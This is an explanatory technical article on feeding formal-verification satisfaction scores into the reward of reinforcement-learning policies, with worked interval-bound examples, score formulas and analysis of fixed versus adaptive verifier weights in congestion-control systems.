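# Formal verification feedback as a reward in reinforcement-learning training

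## What a verifier checks in a neural policy

Formal verification of a neural network uses a computer program to prove that the network's output meets a stated requirement for every input in a given set, including untested ones. In reinforcement learning, the network is usually a policy, the part of a system that decides what to do next, such as which way a robot moves or how fast a computer sends data. Engineers normally run the verification once, after training has ended. Some researchers instead run it during training and reward the learner for behaviour that the program can prove meets the requirement.

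### Reward and rare inputs

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. At each step the system observes a state, a list of numbers that describes its situation, and its policy maps that state to an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns the step a number, called the task reward. For a data sender, the task reward might be the amount of data delivered minus a penalty for delay.

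Training adjusts the weights of the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards in a run, averaged over everything that chance can do. In the notation of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the value of a policy π from a starting state s₀ is

V_π(s₀) = E( R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ),

where R is the reward function, a₀ to a_T are the actions, and E stands for the average over the runs that π produces from s₀. Many versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which makes no difference to what follows.

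Expected return weights each outcome by how often it happens. Suppose a policy fails in a situation that comes up once in a million runs, and each failure lowers the return by 1,000 points. The expected return falls by a thousandth of a point, too little to notice among the ordinary fluctuations of training. Testing would probably miss the failure too, because 100,000 trial runs would not include the situation about nine times in ten. The policy's actions also determine which states come next, which *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) treats as central to the problem. For example, a sender that keeps queues short throughout training encounters almost no long ones, so training does little to shape how its neural network responds to them.

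Deliberately searching for bad inputs helps, but failing to find any does not prove that none exist. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tested a small network that reads handwritten digits. They looked for a slight change to a picture of an eight that would alter the network's answer, using a standard gradient search of 200 steps with ten random restarts. The network still read an eight after the worst change this search found. An exhaustive search then found another change, within the same limit, that made the network read the picture as a two.

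### Properties and counterexamples

A proof needs an exact requirement. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, builds his requirements from a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. Write X for the set of inputs that matter and Y for the set of acceptable outputs. A property of a policy f then has the form:

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

An example is the rule "when queues are long, do not send faster". Data on the internet wait in queues inside routers, and a sender that speeds up when those queues are nearly full makes the delay worse. X could contain every state in which the queue is at least 80 per cent full, whatever the other measurements are, and Y every change in sending rate that is zero or negative. A counterexample is any state in X at which the policy speeds up, and one is enough to disprove the property. Testing sampled states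 cannot prove that no counterexample exists, because X contains infinitely many states.

Properties in aviation take the same form. Albarghouthi describes one from a 2017 study by Katz and colleagues, which looked at a network that steers an aircraft away from others. The network scores each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. The property is that the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500 whenever the network's own aircraft is fast and the other is slow and at least 55,947 feet away.

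A property of this kind covers one decision. It leaves out how the environment responds, and Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy which is sound at every single step can still go wrong over a long run as small errors add up. (They also use Y for the unsafe outputs, the reverse of the convention here, which matters to anyone who compares formulas.)

Here, a verifier is a program that tries to prove a property for all inputs in X. If it succeeds, it returns the proof, called a certificate. Recent writing on robotics uses the word much more loosely. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 "verifiers", meaning anything that maps a robot's candidate behaviour to a score. These include people who watch videos, neural networks trained to recognise success, and a policy's own measure of its uncertainty. Formal proof makes up only part of one of the survey's four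 families. The distinction matters because a learned judge can be wrong about the rare inputs that motivate verification.

### Sending a whole set through the network

A verifier can compute bounds on a network's outputs without running the network on every input, which would be impossible for an infinite set. The bounds are sound if they are guaranteed to contain every output the network can give on X. If everything between sound bounds lies in Y, the property holds.

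The fastest common way to get sound bounds is interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with an interval and passes the intervals forward layer by layer. Most layers have two parts. The first is linear: it multiplies its input by a matrix M of weights and adds a vector b, the bias. The second is usually a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest alone. For the linear part, describe the incoming intervals by their centres c and their radii e (half their widths). Then

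new centre = Mc + b, and new radius = |M|e,

where |M| is the matrix M with every minus sign removed. The signs drop out because a negative weight turns an interval round without making it narrower. For the ReLU, apply the function to both ends of each interval, which is enough because a ReLU never decreases as its input grows. Gowal and colleagues put the cost of the whole procedure at about two ordinary passes through the network.

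A toy policy makes the arithmetic concrete. Let it have two inputs, the queue length q as a share of the buffer and the rate g at which the queue is growing, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(q + g − 0.5) and h₂ = ReLU(q − g − 0.5).

Its output, the change in sending rate, is 0.2 − h₁ − h₂. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds zero when q lies between 0.8 and 1 and g between −0.4 and 0.4. The inputs q and g have centres 0.9 and 0 and radii 0.1 and 0.4. The linear rule gives both hidden units a centre of 0.4 and a radius of 0.5, so each lies between −0.1 and 0.9 before the ReLU and between 0 and 0.9 after it. The output layer has centre 0.2 − 0.45 − 0.45 = −0.7 and radius 0.9, which bounds the output between −1.6 and 0.2. The proof fails because the upper bound is above zero.

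Yet the property is true. Algebra shows that h₁ + h₂ is always at least 0.6 on this set, so the real output lies between −0.8 and −0.4 and the policy always slows down. The upper bound of 0.2 would require both hidden units to be zero at once, which cannot happen because h₁ reaches zero only when the queue is shrinking fast and h₂ only when it is growing fast. Interval arithmetic misses this because it keeps a separate range for each unit. Albarghouthi gives a starker example, a network that adds an input to its own negative. Its output is always zero, but for inputs between 0 and 1 the interval method gives bounds of −1 and 1.

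The usual remedy is to cut X into pieces and bound each one separately. In the toy policy a single cut, at g = 0, is enough:

| | All of X | g from 0 to 0.4 | g from −0.4 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.5 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Output | −1.6 to 0.2 | −1.2 to −0.1 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Proof that output ≤ 0 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |

The two halves together cover X, so the two small proofs make one complete proof. Better bounds also help. The verifier α,β-CROWN bounds the output by linear functions of the input, which preserves some of the links that plain intervals lose. When its bounds are still too loose, it repeatedly splits the input set, and it can process tens of thousands of pieces at a time on a graphics processor. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains the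 verifier for control engineers.

### What a failed proof means

Sound bounds never prove a false property. If some state in X made the policy speed up, the output at that state would be positive, the bounds would have to contain it, and the proof would fail. A proof can also fail when the property is true, because the bounds may be too wide. A failed proof therefore doesn't show whether the policy breaks the rule, so α,β-CROWN has three possible answers: verified, falsified (with a counterexample) and unknown.

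*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval bound propagation is sound but incomplete.

Szász and colleagues point out that "never" may not hold on a real computer, because the proof assumes exact real numbers while the computer rounds. The rounded result depends on the precision and on the order of the operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. They built networks with hidden behaviour that such differences trigger, and these networks fooled every verifier they tested. These networks were designed as an attack, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so contrived. Still, a property that barely holds in exact arithmetic may fail on a real computer, which is a reason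 to require some margin.

### Why exact answers are expensive

A complete verifier would settle every case given enough time, but ReLUs can make the check very slow. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and the check is a routine calculation. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, so thirty ReLUs can allow more than a billion.

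Cleverer methods can skip most of the patterns most of the time, but probably not always. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method always finds one in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The proof translates logical formulas into networks. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input, small groups of neurons compute "and", "or" and "not", and the network can reach a certain output exactly when some assignment of the variables makes the formula true. A fast exact verifier would therefore also be a fast way to determine whether any such formula can be made true.

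Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard even for networks with one layer and one output, though it becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result to networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and layers only four neurons wide. The hardness also does not depend on finely tuned weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) adds a small random error to every weight and proves, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no exact verifier can be fast on average over that noise for all starting networks.

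All these theorems are about the worst case. Soltanalian says that his does not show typical trained networks to be hard to verify, and exact methods have done better in practice than the theory suggests. By 2021, according to Albarghouthi, they had handled networks of around a hundred thousand ReLUs. If the usual assumptions hold, the theorems rule out a guarantee that a verifier will finish in time, so a verifier with a time limit will sometimes have to return "unknown".

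### Before or after the weights are final

How much this matters depends on when the verifier runs. A final check after training can take hours because the weights are fixed, and its certificate applies to the network that will be deployed. If it finds a counterexample, the engineers have more work to do. When the verifier provides feedback during training, each update produces a new network to which the last certificate no longer applies. The check must therefore be fast enough to repeat many times, which favours quick, loose bounds over exact answers. A yes-or-no result also gives the learner little guidance, since a policy on the verge of a proof gets the same "no" as a hopeless one. Researchers therefore turn the bounds into a satisfaction score, which measures how close the verifier comes to proving the property. This score depends on the bounds as well as on the policy's behaviour.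 The toy policy obeys its rule in every state, but a check without the cut at g = 0 would give it a lower score, and training on that score would favour changing the weights even though the policy already behaved correctly.

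## Writing the property and scoring how nearly it holds

Before training starts, engineers choose the input set X and the acceptable outputs Y, decide which inputs the verifier will treat as intervals, and pick a formula that computes a satisfaction score by comparing the resulting bounds with Y. Different choices can give the same policy very different scores.

### Choosing X and Y

*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the long-queue rule for a neural network that controls congestion on the internet. The network adjusts the congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit before it waits for acknowledgements. The window must not grow if the queueing delay, on a scale from 0 to 1, has stayed at 0.75 or above for the last few steps, and it must not shrink if the delay has stayed at 0.25 or below. In each condition, X is a band of delays and Y is a range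 of changes to the window. The property does not restrict the controller when the delays lie between the two bands or have only just entered one.

Other properties compare two decisions of the same policy. For example, a sender that sees more packet loss should not speed up. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, write such requirements as

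for every x in X and every permitted change s, f(x + s) − f(x) ≤ d,

where f is the policy, s raises one input (here the loss rate) by a small amount, and d is a tolerance. Earlier work on networking policies mostly checked the surroundings of single states that an expert had picked by hand. Checking a whole region can expose failures that nobody would think to look for. In a policy that allocates radio capacity in a mobile network, Zangooei and colleagues found a quiet, lightly loaded state in which a change of 0.001 in the inputs raised the allocation from 3 units to 29, out of 30.

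Interval bound propagation handles such comparisons badly because it bounds the two decisions separately. If the output ranges from 0 to 10 over X, the bounds on the difference will be about −10 and 10, even for a policy that barely reacts to the change. Zangooei and colleagues used slower, more precise verifiers with a limit of 600 seconds per query, which is far too long for a check that runs at every training step. Yang and colleagues made their own robustness property easier to check by comparing everything with one observed state. Their property requires that noise of up to 5 per cent in the measured delay change the window by at most 1 per cent. The verifier then has only one range to bound, but the certificate covers only states near the observed one.

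### Choosing which inputs become intervals

A policy usually has more inputs than the property mentions. The controller in *C3* also observes throughput, packet loss and round-trip time, among other things. Yang and colleagues use intervals for the delay alone and keep the other inputs at the values observed at that step. Letting those inputs range over every possible value would cover every state but make the bounds very loose.

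The toy policy from the previous section shows how much this helps. Its inputs were the queue length q and the growth rate g, and the proof failed over the full range of both, with output bounds of −1.6 and 0.2. If g is fixed at an observed value of 0.1 and only q varies, from 0.8 to 1, the hidden unit h₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and h₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The output then lies between −0.8 and −0.4, so the proof succeeds without a cut. But the certificate covers only queues that grow at exactly 0.1, and the verifier has to repeat the check when g changes.

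Better verifiers also settle fewer queries when the input sets are wider. One of the policies that Zangooei and colleagues studied uses 25 inputs to choose the quality of streamed video. Their tools settled most queries when each input covered the middle 60 to 80 per cent of its operating range, but more queries timed out as the coverage rose to 100 per cent.

### Bounding the quantity that Y restricts

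Y sometimes restricts a quantity computed from the network's output rather than the output itself. In *C3*, the network outputs a number *a* between −1 and 1, and the new window is 2²ᵃ times the window suggested by Cubic, a conventional congestion-control algorithm. The verifier has to pass its bounds on *a* through this formula and then subtract the previous window.

Suppose the delay is high, the bounds on a are −0.5 and 0, and Cubic suggests a window of 100 packets. The new window then lies between 50 and 100. If the previous window was 80, the change lies between −30 and 20, and the verifier cannot prove that the window won't grow. If the previous window was 100, the change lies between −50 and 0 and the proof succeeds, even though the network and the bounds on a are the same.

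### From a verdict to a score

The simplest verifier reward would be 1 for a proof and 0 for anything else. Early in training it would almost always be 0, because an untrained network satisfies the property only by chance. Yang and colleagues call such a reward sparse and point out that there are usually many more ways to fail a property than to satisfy it. Even a fully trained controller may rarely earn a 1. Orca, the controller that *C3* builds on, is trained on the task reward alone and passed the full robustness check at fewer than 5% of steps.

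Yang and colleagues therefore give partial credit. Write B for the set of outputs between the bounds. Their score, here called the overlap score, is

- 0 if B lies entirely outside Y,
- 1 if B lies entirely inside Y,
- volume(B ∩ Y) / volume(B) otherwise.

For a single output, volume means length. In the example with a previous window of 80, B runs from −30 to 20 and Y contains everything up to zero, so 30 of the 50 packets lie in Y and the score is 0.6. The formula divides by the size of B alone, so it still works when Y is infinitely large. With several outputs, the shares multiply, so a policy with five outputs that each have 90 per cent of their range inside the permitted limits scores 0.59.

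The paper calls this quantity a distance, which is confusing because a higher value is better. *Canopy*, a later version of the same work, describes the approach as "quantitative certification".

If a property has several parts, Yang and colleagues average the parts' scores. A controller that provably obeys the long-delay half and completely fails the short-delay half gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as one that scores 0.5 on each. Taking the lower of the two scores would distinguish these controllers, but then improving on the better half would not raise the overall score.

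### A worked example

The overlap score is easy to misread as the share of inputs on which the policy behaves well. A very small network shows why this is wrong. It has one input x, two separate hidden units that both compute ReLU(x), and the output

y = ReLU(x) − 0.8·ReLU(x).

Let X be the interval from 0 to 1 and let the property be y ≥ 0. The output is 0.2x, so the property holds for every input in X. Interval bound propagation again treats the hidden units as unrelated and gives each the range 0 to 1. The computed output range therefore runs from 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 to 1 − 0 = 1. The part of this range in Y, where y ≥ 0, has length 1 out of a total of 1.8, so the network scores 1/1.8 ≈ 0.556 even though it satisfies the property for every input in X.

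Cutting X into pieces narrows the bounds. With two equal pieces, the bounds are −0.4 to 0.5 on the lower half and −0.3 to 0.6 on the upper half. These give scores of 0.556 and 0.667, which average 0.611. Five equal pieces average 0.778:

| Piece of X | True output | Bounds | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.04 | −0.16 to 0.20 | 0.556 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.04 to 0.08 | −0.12 to 0.24 | 0.667 |
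| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.08 to 0.12 | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.778 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.12 to 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.32 | 0.889 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.16 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.36 | 1 |

For n equal pieces, with n at least 5, the average is 1 − 10/(9n). Fifty pieces give 0.978, but no number of equal pieces gives 1, because the piece next to zero always scores 0.556, however small it is. The true output at x = 0 is exactly on the edge of Y, so any looseness in the bounds puts part of them outside Y. If the property were y ≥ −0.01, 80 pieces would be enough to prove it completely. A small margin between the policy's output and the limit set by the property can therefore determine whether a proof is possible.

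The share of pieces with a complete proof also depends on the number of pieces, so shares are comparable only when that number is the same. In this example, the same network has a complete proof for one piece out of 5 when X is cut into five, and for 46 out of 50 when it is cut into fifty. Yang and colleagues used five pieces during training, as a compromise between precision and computation, and fifty when they evaluated the finished controllers.

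Unequal pieces can cover the same range with fewer proofs. The proof for this network succeeds on any piece whose lower end is at least 0.8 times its upper end. Twelve pieces with cuts at 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on therefore prove the property for every x above 0.07, a slightly larger range than the 46 successful pieces out of fifty equal ones cover. Many verifiers try to use fewer pieces by splitting only those where a proof has failed. An average over unequal pieces should weight each by its size, or the score will depend mostly on the regions the verifier cut most finely.

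Cutting takes a lot of computation when many inputs are intervals. Cutting each input into five pieces gives 25 combinations for two inputs and about 3 × 10¹⁷ for the video policy's 25 inputs.

As the pieces shrink, the average score generally approaches the share of X on which the policy obeys the property. Marzari and colleagues describe methods that compute the failing region directly. In their comparison, an exact method took 6,352 seconds on an aircraft collision-avoidance task, while an approximate one found 91 per cent of the region in 13 seconds. Even 13 seconds is slow for a computation repeated at every training step.

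### Higher scores without better behaviour

With any practical number of pieces, a policy can raise its score just by becoming easier to bound. If training changes the small network to y = 0.2·ReLU(x), every output stays the same, but the bounds shrink to 0 and 0.2 and the score rises from 0.556 to 1.

A network that is easy to bound can be useful, since it is also easier to check after training and need not earn less task reward. Zangooei and colleagues trained two versions of the video policy, one with about 103,000 parameters and one with about 27,000. The two earned nearly identical rewards during training, but for one property the verifier left about 45 per cent fewer queries unanswered on the smaller version.

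The learner can also raise the score by changing its behaviour more than the property requires. Adding 0.8 to every output of the original network moves the bounds to 0 and 1.8, which gives the maximum score. The policy already obeyed the property, so the shift only makes its actions more extreme. For a congestion controller, this would mean cutting the window sharply in states where holding it steady would have been enough.

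Widening the bounds on the permitted side can also raise the score. If the weight on the first hidden unit grows from 1 to 7.2, the bounds become −0.8 and 7.2 and the score rises to 0.9. The lower bound, which prevents a proof, is still −0.8.

### Where the score is flat

The overlap score gives no guidance when the bounds miss Y completely. Under the long-delay half of the congestion property, a controller that is certain to add 1 to 5 packets scores 0, and so does one that is certain to add 400 to 500, even though the first is much closer to satisfying the property.

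Researchers on object detection met the same problem. Their networks draw boxes around objects in a picture, and a common score divides the area that the drawn box shares with the correct one by the total area the two cover. *Wise-IoU* (2023) shows that the gradient of this score with respect to the width of the overlap is zero when the boxes do not touch, so training cannot use it to move them closer. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) describes one repair, which draws the smallest box that contains both and adds a penalty for the share of it that neither covers. The penalty falls as the boxes approach each other. This repair does not carry over directly to a property such as y ≥ 0, because Y has no upper bound and the enclosing interval would be infinitely long.

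Another repair lets the overlap go negative. *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2019) defines a signed overlap, which subtracts the larger of the two starting edges from the smaller of the two finishing edges in each direction and counts the area as negative if the boxes are apart. For output bounds, the same idea gives the length of the overlap, or minus the length of the gap, divided by the width of the bounds. A simpler choice is the signed margin, the distance from the worst bound to the edge of Y, with a minus sign if that bound lies outside. For the property y ≥ 0 the signed margin is just the lower bound. The three measures rank policies differently:

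| Bounds on y | Overlap score | Signed overlap | Signed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| −0.8 to 1 | 0.556 | 0.556 | −0.8 |
| −0.8 to 7.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| −0.2 to −0.1 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |
| −10 to −5 | 0 | −1 | −10 |

The signed overlap removes the flat region, but it divides the gap by the width of the bounds, so a narrow miss and a very large one can both score −1. A policy could also reduce its penalty by becoming harder to bound. The signed margin avoids both problems, and it gives no credit for widening the bounds on the permitted side. However, it ranks a policy with bounds of −0.2 and −0.1, which certainly breaks the rule on every input, above one with bounds of −0.8 and 1, which may never break it. That ranking is acceptable only if small violations are harmless.

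*A Systematic IoU-Related Method* (2021) proposes a compromise for object detection that keeps the ordinary overlap when the boxes meet and uses a negative number that falls with distance when they do not. A verifier could similarly use the overlap score when there is overlap and subtract the plain gap from zero when there is none, which would give the last two rows of the table −0.1 and −5. Policies could still raise their scores by widening the bounds on the permitted side.

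All these signed measures can leave the range from 0 to 1, so engineers have to rescale or cap them before using them as a satisfaction score. A cap at the bottom brings back a flat region, though further from Y. A cap at the top is useful with the signed margin, because otherwise the policy could keep increasing its reward by moving deeper into Y.

The flat region may matter less than the table suggests. *A Systematic IoU-Related Method* points out that training on a batch of boxes can continue as long as some of them overlap, although the others still make the results worse. Splitting X into pieces has a similar effect, since the average changes as soon as the bounds on one piece reach Y. Loose bounds also help. The score rises from 0 to 1 over 10 units of movement into Y if B has a width of 10, but over only 0.1 units if B has a width of 0.1. More precise verification therefore makes the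 score on each piece closer to a yes-or-no verdict, which makes a signed measure more valuable.

### Properties that demand too little

A policy can earn a perfect score on a property that does nothing to improve it. If X is empty, every policy satisfies the property, because no input could violate it. An X that contains only states the policy never encounters is almost as useless and much harder to spot. A threshold that the queue never reaches in practice would have this effect.

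The choice of intervals can also introduce unrealistic states into X. When the verifier in *C3* checks a high delay, it keeps the round-trip time at its observed value. But the round-trip time includes the queueing delay, so a long delay hardly ever occurs with a short round trip. Histories cause a similar problem, because the video policy receives measurements from the last eight steps, and most arbitrary combinations of eight measurements would never arise in a real connection.

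Zangooei and colleagues argue that such extra states do not weaken a safety guarantee, because a policy that is safe on all of X is also safe on the part that occurs. This is true for a final check, but in training an unrealistic state lowers the score as much as a realistic one, and the policy may give up task reward to behave well in situations that cannot happen. Zangooei and colleagues suggest removing unrealistic states by adding conditions on X, such as a rule that excludes certain trends in the measurements. Interval bound propagation accepts only a separate range for each input, so engineers who use it can only approximate such conditions, by cutting X into pieces and discarding those in which no state meets the conditions.

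Y can also be too lenient. For the video policy, Zangooei and colleagues checked that the chosen quality does not fall when the connection improves. Their queries rule out only drops of three or more levels, out of six, so a policy still passes if it drops two levels, from 4,300 to 1,850 kilobits per second, when the connection gets faster. Some tolerance is reasonable because a policy may have good reasons for small fluctuations, but a proof with this much tolerance is little evidence that the policy makes good decisions.

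The worst choice of Y is one that a policy can satisfy by ignoring its inputs. A network with a constant output is perfectly robust to noise, and it also meets any requirement that its output not fall as some input rises. Both halves of the congestion property have the same weakness because they permit a change of zero. A controller that never changes its window obeys them in every state, so only the task reward discourages a policy from doing nothing. (In *C3*, a constant network output would not keep the window fixed, because Cubic's suggestion keeps changing, but it would fully satisfy the robustness property.) Engineers can detect the problem before training by scoring a constant policy. They can also strengthen Y, for example by requiring the window to shrink by at least 1 per cent when delays are long and to grow by at least 1 per cent when they are short. No fixed window satisfies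 both requirements, but the stricter rule may force changes when the best action is to wait.

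## Adding the score to the reward, and what the learner then optimises

Once a verifier can score a policy, training can add that score to the task reward as a verifier reward. The usual derivation starts by requiring the policy to have a certificate, then relaxes that requirement into an objective that an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can optimise but that no longer requires a proof.

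### From a required proof to a weighted sum

In *C3*, Yang and colleagues start from the problem an engineer would ideally solve:

maximise E[R(τ)] over the policies π for which the verifier returns a certificate.

Here E is again the average over runs τ, and R(τ) is the discounted task reward of a run. The condition excludes every policy without a certificate, however well it performs the task.

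The first step replaces this yes-or-no condition with the satisfaction score. Let v(s) be the score the verifier computes for the policy at state s, V(τ) the discounted sum of these scores over a run, and C(π) the average of V(τ). No score exceeds 1, so C(π) has a largest possible value, C_max, which it reaches when the score is 1 at every step. The problem becomes

maximise E[R(τ)] subject to C(π) = C_max.

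This is already weaker than a certificate for all of X, because the verifier computes scores only at states the policy visits and keeps most inputs at their observed values. A controller that never encounters heavy packet loss during training can reach C_max without any proof about its behaviour under heavy loss.

The second step moves the condition into the objective, using a multiplier μ that acts as a price on missing score:

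minimise over μ ≥ 0 the maximum over π of E[R(τ)] + μ(C(π) − C_max).

The bracketed term is zero for a policy that meets the condition and negative for any other. Since μ can grow without limit, the penalty for any shortfall eventually exceeds the task reward the policy could gain.

This version has the same best value as the constrained problem only under certain conditions. Yang and colleagues obtain this equality by allowing random mixtures of controllers, which makes the set of candidates convex. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves it for policies that may choose actions at random, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraint by a margin. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) extends the result to deterministic policies, the kind *C3* trains, and also assumes a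 margin.

The condition C(π) = C_max leaves no margin, because no policy can score above the maximum. Suppose the best average task reward available at an average score of s is 0.6 + 0.3√(1 − s), so that each further gain in score lowers the task reward by more than the last. For any multiplier μ of at least 0.15, the best policy then has a score of 1 − (0.15/μ)². A multiplier of 1 gives 0.9775 and a multiplier of 9 gives 0.9997, but no finite multiplier gives 1. A required score of 0.98 would need a multiplier of only about 1.06. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) gives a general version of this result. For task returns between 0 and 1, the best multiplier is at most 1 divided by the margin, and this bound grows to infinity as the margin shrinks to zero.

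The third step is the one that makes the method practical. Yang and colleagues fix the multiplier in advance, leave out the mixtures, and drop C_max because it is a constant. Dividing everything by 1 + μ and writing λ for μ/(1 + μ) gives

maximise E[(1 − λ)R(τ) + λV(τ)].

At each step the learner receives (1 − λ) times the task reward plus λ times the verifier reward, and any standard algorithm can optimise the sum. A verifier weight λ of 0.25 corresponds to a multiplier of one third on the verifier reward when the task reward has a weight of 1.

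Fixing the multiplier loses the most, because the penalty for a missing proof no longer rises when the policy ignores it. A policy can therefore accept the penalty and keep the extra task reward. Dropping C_max removes the only reference to the target score, though it does not change which policy is best if all runs have the same length. If a policy can make its runs longer, it can collect more verifier reward by doing so, because scores are never negative. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective only "nudges" the learner towards a certified controller.

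### Three policies and one weight

Suppose training can produce three policies, with the following averages per step:

| Policy | Task reward | Score | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.25 | Total at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.840 | 0.750 | 0.600 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.790 | 0.775 | 0.750 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.640 | 0.700 | 0.800 |

Only C has a proof at every step, so the constrained problem allows only C. At λ = 0.25, the weight Yang and colleagues used for their main results, B has the highest total. A learner that started with C and optimised perfectly would switch to B, which lacks a complete proof. Longer training would not help, because the learner is trained to maximise the total.

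Moving from A to B lowers the task reward by 0.1 and raises the score by 0.4, so it increases the combined reward when 0.4λ is greater than 0.1(1 − λ), or when λ is above 0.2. Moving from B to C lowers the task reward by 0.2 and raises the score by only 0.3, so it increases the combined reward only when λ is above 0.4. An engineer who does not yet know which policies training can produce cannot calculate these thresholds, and has to train at several weights and compare the results. In *C3*, higher weights shortened delays but left more bandwidth unused.

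The thresholds also depend on the units of the task reward. If the task rewards were 9, 8 and 6 instead of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, B would overtake A at a λ of about 0.71 and C would overtake B at about 0.87, so a λ of 0.25 would select A. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by rescaling the two gradients so that the task and the safety requirement have equal influence when the multiplier is 1.

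### A reward that is meant to change the best policy

Engineers often add rewards to speed up learning, such as a small bonus for moving towards a goal, and they usually want the best policy to stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to guarantee this. The engineer chooses any fixed function Φ of the state, called a potential, and gives the learner an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. When these extra rewards are discounted and summed over a long run, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. No policy can change the starting state, so the bonus shifts every policy's total by the same amount.

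In the example above, A would still rank highest under potential-based shaping, regardless of the potential or the size of the bonus. The shaping would only affect how the learner arrives at A. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each action is.

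Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other added reward can change which policy is best, unless the engineer knows more about the environment. A verifier reward is meant to do this. If policy A is best for the task but has a poor score, the verifier reward should make some other policy better than A, even though that policy earns less task reward. The two rewards agree only if the best policy for the task also has the highest score.

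If the score itself were used as a potential, the bonuses for a network with fixed weights would sum to minus the score at the starting state. Unlike the sum for an ordinary potential, this one depends on the network and is higher when the network's score is lower, so the method would not combine the advantages of both.

### Levels that no fixed weight can reach

Suppose the engineer would accept a score of 0.8, and that training can also produce a policy D with a task reward of 0.7 and a score of 0.8. D is now the best acceptable policy, because C has a task reward of only 0.6. But D beats B only when λ is above 0.5 and beats C only when λ is below one third, so no value of λ gives D the highest combined reward.

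Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give the general reason in *Position*. If we plot the best task reward against the score, a weighted sum can reach only the points where a straight line touches the curve from outside, and D lies in a dent in the curve. A random mixture of controllers fills the dent. Using B for two thirds of connections and C for the rest gives an average score of 0.8 and an average task reward of 0.733, which is better than D. The theory behind the multiplier relies on such mixtures, but they are poorly suited to a safety property because two thirds of the connections would run on a controller without a complete proof.

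Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a fixed weight makes it easy to relax a requirement unnoticed. Lowering a required score from 1 to 0.8 is a visible decision, whereas lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.25 looks like routine tuning. They accept fixed weights for preferences that have no natural threshold. A verifier reward could reasonably count as such a preference if the engineer only wants a policy that is easier to certify later, but not if the property is a condition for deployment.

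In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The same 20 numbers, used as step sizes for a multiplier that adapts during training, hit the target 15 times. The adaptive method reached 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They note that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that works, so the experiment shows only that the adaptive method is easier to tune.

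### Raising the weight until the condition holds

An adaptive multiplier rises when the policy misses the required score and falls when the policy exceeds it:

new μ = max(0, μ + η(c − score)),

where c is the required score and η is the step size. A fixed weight is the special case η = 0.

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) uses this approach for a problem very close to the one in *C3*. It aims for policies whose total reward provably stays high when an adversary slightly distorts what the policy observes. During training, the method computes the gap between the normal total reward and the provable worst case, and raises the multiplier whenever the gap exceeds a tolerance Δ. Because the tolerance is greater than zero, the gap can fall below it, which allows the multiplier to come down again.

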